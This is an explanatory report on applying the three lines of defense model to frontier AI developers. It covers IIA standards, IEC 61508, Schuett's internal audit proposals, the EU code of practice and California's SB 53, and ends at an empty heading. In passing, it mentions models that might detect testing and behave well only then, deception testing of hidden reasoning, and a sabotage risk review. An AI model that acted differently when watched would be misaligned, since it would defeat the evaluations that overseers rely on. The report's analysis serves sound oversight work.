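# Independence and integration of safety functions in AI companies: the three lines of defense model

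## The three lines model and what independence means

Before a frontier AI developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) releases a new model, somebody has to judge whether it is too dangerous to release. If that person reports to the executive who promised customers the product by June, it is hard to say no. Saying no is easier for someone in a separate department who reports to the board of directors, but that person may have first seen the model last week and know little about it.

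The three lines model, which spread from banking, sets out who makes such judgments and to whom they report. In the first line, the people who build and ship the product are responsible for the risks it creates. In the second, risk and compliance specialists support, monitor and challenge them. In the third, internal auditors check both groups and report to the board, which oversees management and can replace the chief executive. Critics of this separation would rather put safety staff inside the teams that build the product. Independence and integration each have several parts, so a company can adopt some parts of either without the rest, and much of the dispute depends on which parts people have in mind.

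### Where the model came from

Nobody has established who invented the three lines model. *Three Lines of Defence* (Davies and Zhivitskaya, 2018) calls its origins "opaque", and *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) lists theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national bank supervisors agree on common standards, suggested something similar in 1999. The name probably first appeared in print in 2003, either in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, or in a paper by Roman Kräussl. The regulator's report noted that many firms had already adopted the approach, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a history and commentary from Protecht, which sells risk software. European federations of risk managers and internal auditors drew the model as a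 diagram in 2010. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international professional body for auditors who work inside the organizations they audit, adapted that diagram in 2013 and made it famous.

The financial crisis of 2007-2008 did the most to spread the three lines model. Regulators concluded that boards and senior managers had ignored the risks in their own strategies, and began to recommend the model as a remedy. Most listed companies now use some version of it. They adopted it without much proof that it works. Davies and Zhivitskaya call its effectiveness "untested", and four years later Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk.

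### The 2013 and 2020 versions

In the IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013), operational managers run controls day to day and fix them when they fail. Management sets up a second group to help build and monitor those controls. The IIA's diagram lists risk management, compliance, financial control, security, quality and inspection in this group. Internal audit examines everything, including how well the other two groups do their jobs. It gives the board assurance, meaning an evidence-backed statement that controls and risk management work as intended.

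The IIA acknowledged that risk and compliance staff in the second line "cannot offer truly independent analyses" to the board, because they belong to management and may step in to change the controls themselves. Senior management sets up the risk department to check the people below it, so a board that wants a check on senior management itself has to rely on the auditors.

The IIA's 2020 revision kept the three roles but relaxed the rules about who may hold them. The revised model has four actors: the governing body (the board), management, internal audit, and external assurance providers such as outside auditors. The board gives management authority and resources and oversees internal audit. Management and internal audit report to the board and coordinate with each other. First- and second-line roles both belong to management and "may be blended or separated", so a team or even one person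 may hold both. The IIA adds in a footnote that the lines are roles, not departments, and that the numbering does not indicate a sequence, since all the roles operate at the same time. In 2013, the IIA had said that risk management is normally strongest with three separate lines, and that lines should be combined only in exceptional cases, such as in small organizations.

The 2020 paper kept internal auditors separate from management. The board hires and fires the chief audit executive, approves and funds the audit plan, and can meet the chief audit executive without managers present. Auditors have unrestricted access to people, resources and data. They make no management decisions and give no assurance on any activity they run or recently ran. The 2020 paper does allow a company to put its risk specialists in the engineering team, provided someone else does the auditing. The common complaint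 that the three lines keep safety staff away from engineers therefore fits the 2013 paper better.

The same revision dropped the word "defense" from the model's name. A year earlier, Richard Chambers, then the IIA's president, had collected complaints about the model in *Evolution*, a publication of the Chartered IIA, the IIA's British affiliate. Some auditors felt that being called the third line of defense undersold their role as advisers. Others thought that the model encouraged silos and taught companies to protect value but never to seek it. When the IIA (2020) announced the new version, it explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. This reasoning suits risks that a company takes with its shareholders' money, but it fits less well when the risk is mass harm to outsiders who had no say in the decision. In adapting the model to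 AI companies, Schuett put harm to individuals and society first and the companies' own legal and reputational risks second.

The IIA replaced the paper again on July 8, 2026. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position*, the new text is mainly for boards and puts more emphasis on accountability and coordination among the lines. Protecht compared it with the 2020 version and found no material change. Mims (2026), in an accounting firm's summary titled *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, also finds the core structure unchanged, with more detail on overlapping duties, outsourcing and safeguards, including one for audit chiefs who take on second-line work. The main addition is a longer discussion of "integrated assurance", in which audit, risk and compliance staff pool their information and give the board a single picture. The IIA recommends this as a mature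 form of coordination but does not require it.

*Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function in the Updated Three Lines*, by the risk-management writer Marks, objects that the revised second line consists of anyone who provides specialized expertise, support, monitoring and challenge. This includes the finance department, much of information security and arguably every production supervisor. Marks recalls that IIA leaders described the 2013 model to him as a way to explain what internal auditors do, never as a structure for companies to adopt. But the 2013 paper does recommend that organizations structure their risk and control processes according to the model, so companies had some reason to adopt it as one. He now doubts that the model changes any decision a board makes. The objection matters for AI developers because a red team, which attacks a model to find its failures, belongs to both the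 first and second lines under the 2026 wording if it also helps build the fixes. Knowing which lines the team belongs to is little help in judging whether it can safely report bad news, which requires knowing who sets its leader's pay.

### The parts of independence

Independence is a checker's freedom from control by those it checks. It has at least five parts, which companies can grant separately. The first is the reporting line, which determines who receives the findings and who can order the checker to drop them. The second is control over pay and careers, which includes setting bonuses, granting promotions and firing. The third is control of the budget, which determines how many people the checker may hire and, at an AI developer, how much computing power its tests may use. The fourth is access to information, which can mean the right to open any file or only to read what the builders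 choose to send. The fifth is the power to halt a release rather than only have an objection recorded in the minutes.

At a company that follows the IIA's 2020 paper exactly, the board hires the head of internal audit, funds the work and guarantees access to every record. But the head of internal audit cannot stop a release. The IIA deliberately withholds that power because auditors who approved releases would end up auditing their own approvals.

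Suppose a company's rules give its chief risk officer a veto over releases. The officer can stop a launch, which no auditor can do, but the chief executive sets the officer's bonus and decides whether the risk team grows or shrinks. A direct line to the board would help, and the IIA allows for one in its 2020 paper and notes that some regulators require it. The IIA still regards second-line roles as "never fully independent from management", whatever the reporting lines, because support and challenge of this kind form part of management's own decisions. This is especially true of an officer with a veto, who takes part in the decision behind every release that goes ahead. A developer that wants both someone who can block a model and an impartial account of whether that person blocks the right ones needs to give those jobs to different people.

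The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that the three lines had failed in British banks, partly because the lines had blurred and partly because front-line staff, whose pay depended on revenue, had higher status than the compliance, risk and audit staff. The Chartered IIA's *Risk management and internal audit* cites this failure as a warning that the model guarantees nothing if challenge between the lines is weak.

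### Degrees of independence

Independence also comes in degrees, which safety engineers have set out in writing. IEC 61508 is the international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems that protect people from dangerous equipment, such as the controls that shut down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high. It requires a functional safety assessment, an investigation of whether the system will reduce risk as much as people are counting on. According to the 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), the assessors finish by recommending acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. A functional safety auditor checks whether a project followed its procedures, while assessors must also judge whether the safety requirements were complete and sufficient.

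The assessor may be an independent person, an independent department or an independent organization, in rising order of distance from the designers. The first edition of the standard, published by the IEC in 1998, already included a table of the minimum independence required. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a guide from the control systems maker Yokogawa, reproduces the 2010 table and explains that the requirement depends on the system's safety integrity level, a grade from 1 to 4 for how much risk reduction the system must provide. For some grades, the table allows either of two neighboring degrees of independence, depending on the company's circumstances. Intertek (2026), a testing company with a commercial interest in outside assessment, offers its services as an independent organization for level 3 and above.

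Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required For Functional* reproduces an explanation in which IEC accepts an in-house body as an independent "organization" if it has the skills and if its management and resources are separate from those of the main development team. Some firms, however, have to hire an outsider even when they need only an independent person or department.

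The IIA ties independence to the role, so auditors always have more of it than risk managers, whatever the company makes. IEC 61508 instead requires more independence when a failure could do more harm. An AI developer that applied the IEC 61508 rule could let someone from another team check a minor update, but require a separately managed unit or an outside evaluator to check a model with dangerous capabilities.

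The engineers' practice also suggests that an independent checker can start early. IEC 61511, the sister standard for process plants, sets five stages for assessment. Assessors review the hazard analysis and safety requirements at the first stage, the design of the safety system at the second, and the validation of the installed equipment at the third. An assessor who has no part in the design can therefore review it while changes are still easy to make, and when independent review does come late, scheduling is part of the reason.

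### What integration means

Integration means placing safety work inside the teams that design and build, so that it shapes early decisions. Like independence, it has several parts: whether safety staff share the builders' meetings, code and daily conversation, whether they join before the main design choices are made, and whether they influence decisions. Staff who join later can only work around those choices, and a specialist may attend every meeting and change nothing. The opposite is bolted-on safety, where people who had no part in the design add safeguards after it is finished.

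This definition does not depend on whom the specialist reports to. A safety engineer can work with the model's designers every day and still report to a separate head of safety, so an integrated specialist can keep some independence. The IIA's "integrated assurance" is a different idea, in which the checkers coordinate with one another and none of them has to join the builders.

The usual theoretical argument for integration starts from Conway's law, the programmer Melvin Conway's claim that a system's structure copies the communication structure of the organization that designs it. If the law holds, a safety team that rarely talks to the designers will tend to produce safeguards that are separate from the rest of the system.

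Integration makes safety staff less independent of the work they review, even when every reporting line is in order. Under the IIA's rule for auditors, an audit chief who also runs the compliance program still answers to the board but can no longer give independent assurance about compliance, so the board must get that assurance from a qualified third party. Likewise, a safety engineer who helped design a safeguard cannot give independent assurance about it.

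As a compromise, banks have created roles between the first and second lines, which they label "1.5" or "1B". FMSB, a standards body for financial markets, urges care with such roles in *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) because they can dilute or fragment responsibility. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, is more relaxed and advises boards to design the lines as activities rather than departments. It considers how people are organized less important than whether they understand their roles and can fulfill them. It also notes that financial regulators push for much sharper separation.

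### One release through the three lines

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is unusually capable in biology and wants to sell access to it from June 1. The company and its numbers are invented, but the roles follow the IIA's 2020 paper and Schuett's account of who would hold them at an AI company.

The research lead owns the model's risks and reports to a manager for the research area, who reports to the chief scientific officer. The lead's team runs a safety evaluation, which tests the model for dangerous capabilities and checks whether its safeguards hold. The team finds that the model could help a novice with several steps of growing a dangerous pathogen. It trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a filter that blocks them. In the team's tests, the filter stops 97 out of 100 attempts. Company policy requires 95, so the lead proposes release. The team knows this model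 better than anyone else in the company. It has the raw transcripts, remembers the training runs that failed, and has heard one engineer say over lunch that the filter was a rush job. It also has a June deadline, and its bonuses depend on meeting it.

The risk team, under the chief risk officer, receives the report twelve days before launch. It knows how the company's other models fared, which the research team mostly does not. But for this model, it sees only a summary and some transcripts that the researchers picked. Schuett cites earlier research on the three lines, which warns that second-line staff may not realize they see only what the first line chooses to show them. In this case, an analyst asks who wrote the hundred attempts and learns that the engineers who built the filter did. The risk team then writes a hundred of its own, some in Hungarian and some spread over several messages,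 and the filter stops 71 of them.

The chief risk officer objects, first to the chief executive and then to the board's risk committee. The risk still belongs to the research lead and the executives above the lead, not to the risk team. The objection also can't stop the launch, because this company's rules give the officer no veto. If the chief executive overruled the objection, the officer could turn only to the board, which can replace the chief executive. In this case, the chief executive postpones the biology features by five weeks and releases the rest.

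Internal audit compares the records of the last six releases with the process that the board approved, rather than testing the filter again. Under the policy, the risk team should get thirty days with each model, but it got eleven on average. Twice, somebody lowered the pass mark for a safeguard after the results had come in, and the risk team allowed it. The auditors report this to the board without asking the chief executive's permission. They probably would not have thought to test the filter in Hungarian, but they can see a pattern across releases, including the risk team's own lapses, that neither of the other groups was looking for. An outside evaluator could add further assurance, though the IIA noted in 2013 that outsiders generally gather less extensive risk information than the three internal lines do.

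A safety specialist on the research team a year earlier might have argued for leaving certain virology papers out of the training data, when doing so would have taken an afternoon. By May the model has been trained on the papers, and a filter is the only fix that fits the schedule. But a specialist who had argued for leaving the papers out could not give the board an independent opinion on whether doing so had worked. Someone who had no part in the decision would have to test that, and would first need to ask the specialist which papers were left out.

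## Proposals for applying the three lines to AI developers

In 2022, Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, looked for AI developers that used the three lines model and found none. The big technology companies had internal audit teams, but their public documents did not mention the model, and the smaller research labs usually had no internal auditors at all. Schuett therefore worked out who would hold each role at an AI developer. Later papers cover internal audit in some detail but offer less guidance on safety researchers and evaluators, who do not fit neatly into any of the lines.

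### Who would hold each role

Schuett assigns the first line to the people who manage the work. At a large technology company, this starts with the manager of a single AI product, or of the AI component of a larger one. At a research lab, it starts with the senior researcher in charge of a project. Responsibility passes up through middle managers to one executive, such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett advises against dividing responsibility between executives, because that can dilute it. Everyone in the first line must identify risks, estimate them, reduce them and report the results to the board. They might reduce a risk by training the model further on carefully chosen data, or by letting customers use it only through an interface that the company controls.

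The second line consists of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team, and a chief risk officer is responsible for the risk management process. Big technology companies already employ risk managers, but they mostly deal with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity. Schuett would widen their duties to cover harm to society rather than create a separate AI risk team, because a separate team could blur who is responsible. The drawback is that risk managers who have spent their careers on litigation would have to challenge a biologist's evaluation of a model.

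Schuett places lawyers in the first line if they are themselves responsible for making the company comply with the law, and in the second if they only write opinions and have no power to decide. The same test is useful for other staff.

Internal audit is the third line. A big technology company could add AI specialists to its existing audit team, while a research lab would need to build a team or at least give one person the job. The auditors would read safety policies for loopholes and might hire an outside red team to find risks that others had missed. They would also review how well the company had implemented the three lines. Schuett would let an ethics board share this work if the board were independent of management but still part of the company.

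### Three benefits and the objections to them

One of three benefits Schuett expects from the three lines model is that fewer risks would go unmanaged. A risk can go unmanaged because two teams each assume the other is handling it, or because the person in charge lacks the time or knowledge. Systematically assigning roles exposes some of these gaps, and auditors look for the rest.

A skeptic might reply that such gaps are rare, or that they involve only minor risks because companies have already dealt with the big ones. Schuett points to several incidents rated moderate or severe in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. This is weak evidence because an entry shows that something went wrong, but usually not whether the company had forgotten to put anyone in charge of preventing it. Schuett concedes that the question remains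 speculative without public data. The skeptic might also doubt that assigning roles matters much compared with having capable people who want to find problems, but Schuett answers that a company needs both.

The second benefit is finding practices that seem sound but fail in use. A company might rely on a single list of risk categories, or never consider that someone could deliberately get around a safeguard. One objection is that companies are already careful when the stakes are high and run long assessments before releasing a major model. Schuett accepts this for obvious dangers but would not rely on companies to take more care whenever the stakes are higher. Some companies may also think they already have the equivalent of internal auditors. Schuett replies that, as far as outsiders can tell, checking risk management is not those people's main job and they are not independent of management.

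Schuett calls this one of the best arguments for the model, and it is probably the strongest of the three because it does not depend on anyone being careless. In the invented example of the biology model, the research team tested its filter diligently, but on a hundred attempts it had written itself.

The third benefit is a better-informed board. Outside directors work part-time and depend heavily on what the executives tell them, so they need an ally inside the company who does not answer to those executives. External auditors could also inform the board, but Schuett notes that they may lack context, that companies may withhold sensitive research from them, and that they usually assess the company at a single point in time.

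A more troubling objection comes from other industries, where people often complain that internal auditors step in too late and side with management. Schuett attributes this to how companies set up their audit teams and whom they hire, not to internal audit itself. That may be right, but then many companies have set up internal audit badly, and an AI developer should expect to do the same unless it knows what they got wrong.

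Schuett acknowledges that the discussion "remains theoretical" because good studies of the model's effects are lacking. The argument also depends heavily on one line, the auditors, who do most of the work of finding bad practices and informing the board, and share the work of closing gaps. A developer that only appointed a chief risk officer would get little of the benefit Schuett describes.

### What internal auditors would do

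*AGI labs need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) covers only the third line, internal audit. It concerns companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. A revised journal version, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2024), applies the argument to frontier developers in general.

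The main advantage of internal auditors over external ones is their constant presence in the company. They can follow a research project that the company would never show to outsiders, and over time they learn the company's unwritten norms, such as which rules people take seriously. They also "supervise the supervisors", as Schuett puts it. For example, the head of internal audit tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer.

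Schuett proposes starting with a head of audit and two full-time auditors, then growing to between three and five auditors over two years. Each audit would occupy at least two people for perhaps two to four weeks. The auditors could recalculate a risk estimate from scratch, or they could ask an engineer to break a safety rule, such as by using an unreleased model without the required approval, and see whether anyone objects.

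The 2024 version puts more emphasis on safety evaluations, which Schuett thinks can mislead a company in four ways. The company may never test for a particular danger. Laboratory results may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in the world. The people who run the tests often built the model, and they may play down bad results without realizing it. Most tests measure only behavior, so a model that could detect when it was being tested might behave well only during the test.

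Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the policy in which it sets out which dangers it will look for and what it will do if it finds them. Several frameworks include a promise to pause development if the safeguards are not good enough. Because a pause would be extremely expensive, the staff who judge the safeguards have a strong incentive to find them adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the staff are really assessing the safeguards or only completing the required steps.

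Schuett admits that audits cost money and cause friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and risk assessment before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have delayed the release by weeks or months. Schuett argues that such delays can also be good for the company, and notes that Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But everyone could see Bard's errors within hours, and a company has much less commercial reason to delay a release over a danger its customers may never notice.

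The benefits also depend on who does the auditing, and few people know both AI and auditing. A company can teach auditors about AI or teach AI governance specialists to audit, and Schuett recommends doing some of each. Auditors from other industries might underestimate the stakes, while the specialists might misjudge what is politically feasible inside a company. In the 2023 paper, Schuett doubts that any candidate for head of audit would meet every requirement and offers no solution.

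The journal version adds the danger of capture, in which overseers gradually adopt the outlook or interests of the people they oversee. Even when auditors report to the board, senior managers often find informal ways to influence them. Schuett therefore also wants external auditors, independent red teams and ethics boards.

In a survey of 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society, 86 percent agreed that AGI labs should have an internal audit team. Companies have been slower to take up the idea. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published frameworks of twelve developers against practices from other high-risk industries. Seven scored 0 percent for involving internal audit, and Microsoft scored highest, with 50 percent. The scores cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a developer that scored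 zero may still have an internal audit team.

### Four choices in designing an audit

A developer that accepts Schuett's argument would still have to decide what its auditors should examine, whom to hire, how often to audit and what information to give the auditors. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare the options in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, written partly to help companies follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

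One proposal distinguishes three levels of audit scope and rates each by how quickly its findings go out of date and how much it slows down releases. The ratings are based on judgment, not measurement.

| Level of audit | What the auditors examine | How fast assurance decays | How much it slows release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Tests for dangerous capabilities, and whether filters and refusals hold | Fast | A lot |
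| System | Access controls, monitoring, incident response and protection against theft | Moderately | Moderately |
| Governance | Who may approve a release, and how concerns reach the board | Slowly | A little |
| All three combined | The links between technical risk and oversight | Slowly | Moderately |

Findings about a model go out of date quickly because developers keep changing it and people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). The rules about who may approve a release change much less often. Combining all three levels takes the most resources, but if controls at one level get worse, those at another may detect the problem or make up for it.

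The ratings suggest that a company that mostly wanted to look well audited would choose a governance audit, which is cheap, stays valid for a long time and barely disturbs the engineers, but such an audit can miss the danger completely. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit bureau Equifax had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but it failed to fix known weaknesses in its software. An audit of only the model can miss weak security, since a thief could copy the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, even if the model reliably refuses harmful requests. An audit of the surrounding systems can establish whether the company would notice a jailbreak but not how often jailbreaks succeed.

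How often to audit depends on the level being audited. Organizations typically review their high-risk areas once a year, and Gomez and colleagues consider that reasonable for governance and for stable systems. But they cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual model audit would miss about two releases out of three. They suggest auditing the riskiest areas every quarter or half-year, especially after a safety incident or an unexpected jump in capabilities. When something unexpected happens, auditors could do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, with a more limited conclusion. Software could check logs and access controls continuously, but someone would need to verify that it works correctly.

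More auditors would not fully remove the constraint, because each audit also takes safety staff away from their work for interviews and document requests. The auditors' time is also limited. A sample plan in the paper gives 100 days to auditing the company's tests of cyber capabilities, 100 to its safety filters and 80 to its incident response. If these are days of staff time, the three audits would take more than half the combined working year of the two auditors Schuett would start with.

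The choices about hiring and access are connected. In-house auditors know the company and can review secret material without it leaving the company, but outsiders may doubt that they can judge their own employer impartially. An outside firm looks more independent but understands less about how the company works, and its judgment may suffer if it also sells the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary.

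One example is a review by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR worked mostly from Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not directly inspect the underlying sensitive evidence. This protected the sensitive information, but METR had to rely on the word of the company it was reviewing, which is the problem auditing is meant to solve.

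At an AI developer, the internal auditors' right to see everything could extend to model weights, and every additional person with access to the weights makes theft a little easier. The paper sorts information into four kinds by what an auditor can learn from it. Organization charts and policies show what the company intends, and written procedures show how it plans to do it. Interviews and incident records show whether people follow the procedures. Technical material, such as logs, test results and the weights, shows whether the safeguards work.

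Most auditors could do their work without the technical material. Specialists who need it could work in a computing environment with no outside network and no way to copy anything out. OpenAI has already tried a less strict arrangement, in which it gave Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, access to the hidden reasoning of o3 and o4-mini for a limited period and at a limited rate. If a company refuses such access, Gomez and colleagues want the auditors to offer only "limited assurance" and to explain how the missing evidence affects their conclusions.

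### Where safety researchers and evaluators belong

The people best able to audit an AI model's safety often work on the company's own safety team. Gomez and colleagues warn that auditors recruited from that team may audit controls they recently helped to design, unless they first go through a cooling-off period. This warning assumes that safety staff help build the controls. Schuett's paper on the three lines is less definite about their role. It suggests that technical safety, ethics, policy and governance teams could do second-line work, notes that they rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and proposes workshops to change that. But Schuett then concludes that companies should "arguably avoid" giving them second-line duties.

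Schuett's reason is not very strong, because a workshop might well fix the problem he describes. A better reason is that many safety researchers make things that somebody else needs to challenge, though this is true of only some of a safety team's work. Schuett sorts lawyers by their responsibilities, whatever their department, and the same approach works for safety staff.

Inventing a safeguard is first-line work. A researcher who devises a filter, or a way of training a model to refuse dangerous requests, is making part of the product. The researcher decides how the safeguard works and naturally hopes it succeeds, so somebody else must check it. First-line safety researchers can still have a protected budget and report to someone other than a product manager. This matters because product managers might otherwise cut any project that does not help the next launch.

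Research that is not part of any product, such as attempts to understand what happens inside a model, is harder to classify. The company does not need to classify this work until it relies on it. Once the company cites a new method as evidence that a model is not deceiving anyone, the method's inventor has a stake in that evidence. Similarly, a researcher's comments on another team's filter are second-line support until the team adopts the researcher's design.

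Testing a model before release is harder to assign to one line, because the same test can serve two purposes. During training, the builders run tests to find out what to fix, which is first-line work. They need results the same day, and if they had to wait for another department, they would run fewer tests. Just before release, the company runs tests to decide whether to go ahead, and it is important that these testers have no stake in the launch. The risk team should choose those tests, set the pass mark in advance and see all the raw results.

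There is a good argument for leaving even the release tests to the builders, because a test for dangerous capabilities is only as good as the tester's ability to draw them out, and the builders are usually best at that. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) requires testers to try as hard as a likely attacker would. An independent tester who cannot do this will report that a dangerous model is safe, which is as bad as a skilled tester reporting the same thing to protect a bonus.

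But the builders can help with testing without being in charge of it. They can supply tools, specially trained versions of the AI model and advice on how to test its limits, while the risk team decides when the testing is sufficient. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a similar division of work between companies and outsiders. Some participants wanted developers to produce a basic risk model, describing how harm could occur, and outside evaluators to validate, challenge or extend it using their own information.

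The people who test a model should not also decide whether to release it. Campos and colleagues leave such decisions to senior managers, whom the chief risk officer advises and challenges. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic the highest score, 75 percent, for having an executive risk officer, but could not tell whether its Responsible Scaling Officer belonged to the first or the second line. According to Anthropic's framework, the officer approved decisions about training and deployment and also oversaw the framework's implementation. Under the approach taken here, the officer did both first- and second-line work, so someone else needed to check the approvals.

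*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a single, centralized project to build AGI have separate teams for risk monitoring and internal audit. The risk monitoring team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each major checkpoint, such as before training, after training and when staff start using the model internally. The audit team would scrutinize the techniques meant to make the model safe and the project's wider risk management. These roles fit the division between the second and third lines.

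Checking whether the tests were sound is third-line work, at least when it covers the company's testing as a whole. Auditors can check whether the company skips tests it expects to fail, and compare its tests with those of other developers. Schuett also suggests that they try to predict later results from earlier ones, which would give decision-makers some idea of how much to trust the tests. Auditors with enough technical skill could investigate whether a model behaves differently when it is being tested, which Schuett compares to the work of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team. But a team doing this work would count as internal audit only if it reported to the board.

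Schuett also suggests that auditors could oversee discussions of test results and challenge biased interpretations. This is harder to reconcile with the three lines, because auditors who did this before every launch would end up auditing their own work. Challenging a particular result before launch is better left to the risk team or an outside evaluator. The auditors can examine the records afterward, or sit in on a few meetings without taking part in the decision.

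Some people would take safety evaluation away from the company altogether. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) argues that developers' own evaluations cannot ensure safety because developers have commercial incentives, the evaluators are familiar with the model, and testing is only occasional. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a more moderate case for outsiders, arguing that they bring fresh skepticism and can compare companies with each other. It also notes that government institutes in the UK and the US have found problems before release that developers then fixed.

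Outside evaluators help, but AI companies still need internal auditors. An outsider who tests a model once, just before release, will miss problems that arise later and patterns across releases that appear only in the company's records.

Qualified people are still scarce. If safety researchers had to wait a year before auditing their old team, the company would release about three more models in the meantime. If the wait were much shorter, they might be auditing their own work. A small developer could have its researchers swap subjects, so that the person who built the biology filter tests the cyber safeguards and vice versa. This would avoid self-review and might be good enough for the risk team's tests, but it would not give the board independent assurance, because researchers who check each other's work have a reason to be lenient.

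## The lines in the EU code and the White House accord

In 2022, Schuett found no AI developer that used the three lines model. Most of the largest developers have since signed documents that divide responsibility similarly. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) follows the model closely. A one-page accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 has four "layers" that only partly match the three lines.

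### Four responsibilities in the EU code

Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and other independent experts drafted the code, which the EU published in July 2025. It gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations.

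Commitment 8 of the safety chapter divides responsibility for that risk within the company into four parts. Oversight means supervising the company's risk management as a whole. Ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the owners and checking how well they manage the risks. Assurance means telling the board, or another independent body, whether the company's risk management is adequate. These four responsibilities match those of the board and the three lines in the IIA's model.

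A company may share out the responsibilities to suit its own structure, and it needs to involve internal auditors only if it has any. But the code also describes a stricter arrangement that counts as sufficient for companies that want certainty:

- A committee of the board, such as its risk or audit committee, does the overseeing.
- The executives who run research or product development own the risks, and pass parts of that responsibility down to the managers of particular research areas or products.
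- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors them, and must not also run research or product development.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board assurance with the help of an audit team and, where appropriate, outsiders.

The rule about the chief risk officer is stricter than the IIA's 2020 paper, which allows one person to hold both first- and second-line roles. The rule has limited effect because the chief risk officer and the head of research will usually report to the same chief executive. The code also requires less of small companies, which can assign oversight to a single board member.

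### Resources, culture and outside evaluators

Commitment 8 requires a company's leaders to ensure that the people with these responsibilities get enough staff, money, information and computing power, but the code sets no minimum for any of these. Computing power is included because thoroughly testing a large model can take a lot of it, and the people building the models want the same chips.

The code addresses pay and careers only under "risk culture", which companies promise to keep healthy. Its examples of a healthy culture are that staff who assess risks have enough independence, and the right incentives, to judge them without bias, that staff feel free to challenge decisions, that they report in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and that the company does not retaliate against people who take information about systemic risks to the authorities. Because these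 are only examples, a company need not show all of them. A developer could let the executive in charge of a launch set the testers' bonuses and still cite other signs that its culture was healthy.

The code better addresses the complaint that checkers get involved late. A company must do a full risk assessment before putting a model on the market, and must also run lighter tests during development, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Either the builders or the risk team may run these tests.

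The company must also review its safety framework every twelve months, or sooner after a warning sign such as a serious incident. The review must assess whether the framework is still adequate and list any occasions when the company failed to follow it, with the reasons. At the invented company with the biology model, the review should have turned up the two lowered pass marks. But the code does not bar a company from giving the review to its risk team, and here that team had allowed the lower marks, so it might have left them out.

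For most new models with systemic risk, the company must also bring in "independent external" evaluators. The code defines these as people or organizations with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company, whose conclusions the company does not control. The company does not need them if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The definition is stricter than the IIA's rules for internal auditors, who may be employees of the company they audit. Taken literally, it would exclude an evaluator that earned most of its income from one developer. It presumably allows an ordinary fee, since otherwise only charities and governments could do the work.

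### Who signed the code and what the EU can enforce

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing is voluntary, but the Act binds Meta too. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

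These fines are for breaches of the Act, not of the code. The Act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not mention chief risk officers or internal auditors, so the Commission probably could not fine a company just for having no internal audit team. A company that follows the code could still be fined, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

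Commitment 8 probably has more effect through disclosure. A signatory must describe in its framework how it has allocated responsibility for systemic risk. Within five business days of confirming the framework, it must give an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The AI Office can then question an arrangement in which, for example, the head of research also monitors the research department's risks.

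### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and does not require any internal separation. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. Among other things, it must describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out and how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could comply by writing that its head of research approves the research department's own tests, as long as that was true.

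A developer must also follow the framework it publishes, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives companies a legal reason to keep a risk team independent if they have promised to, but also a reason not to make that promise.

SB 53 does give some employees one way to raise concerns without going through management. Large developers must provide an anonymous way for the employees who assess and manage the most serious risks to report dangers. The company must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except anyone a report accuses of wrongdoing. This helps the board learn of a problem that the chief executive is playing down, if an employee reports it.

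### The four layers of the White House accord

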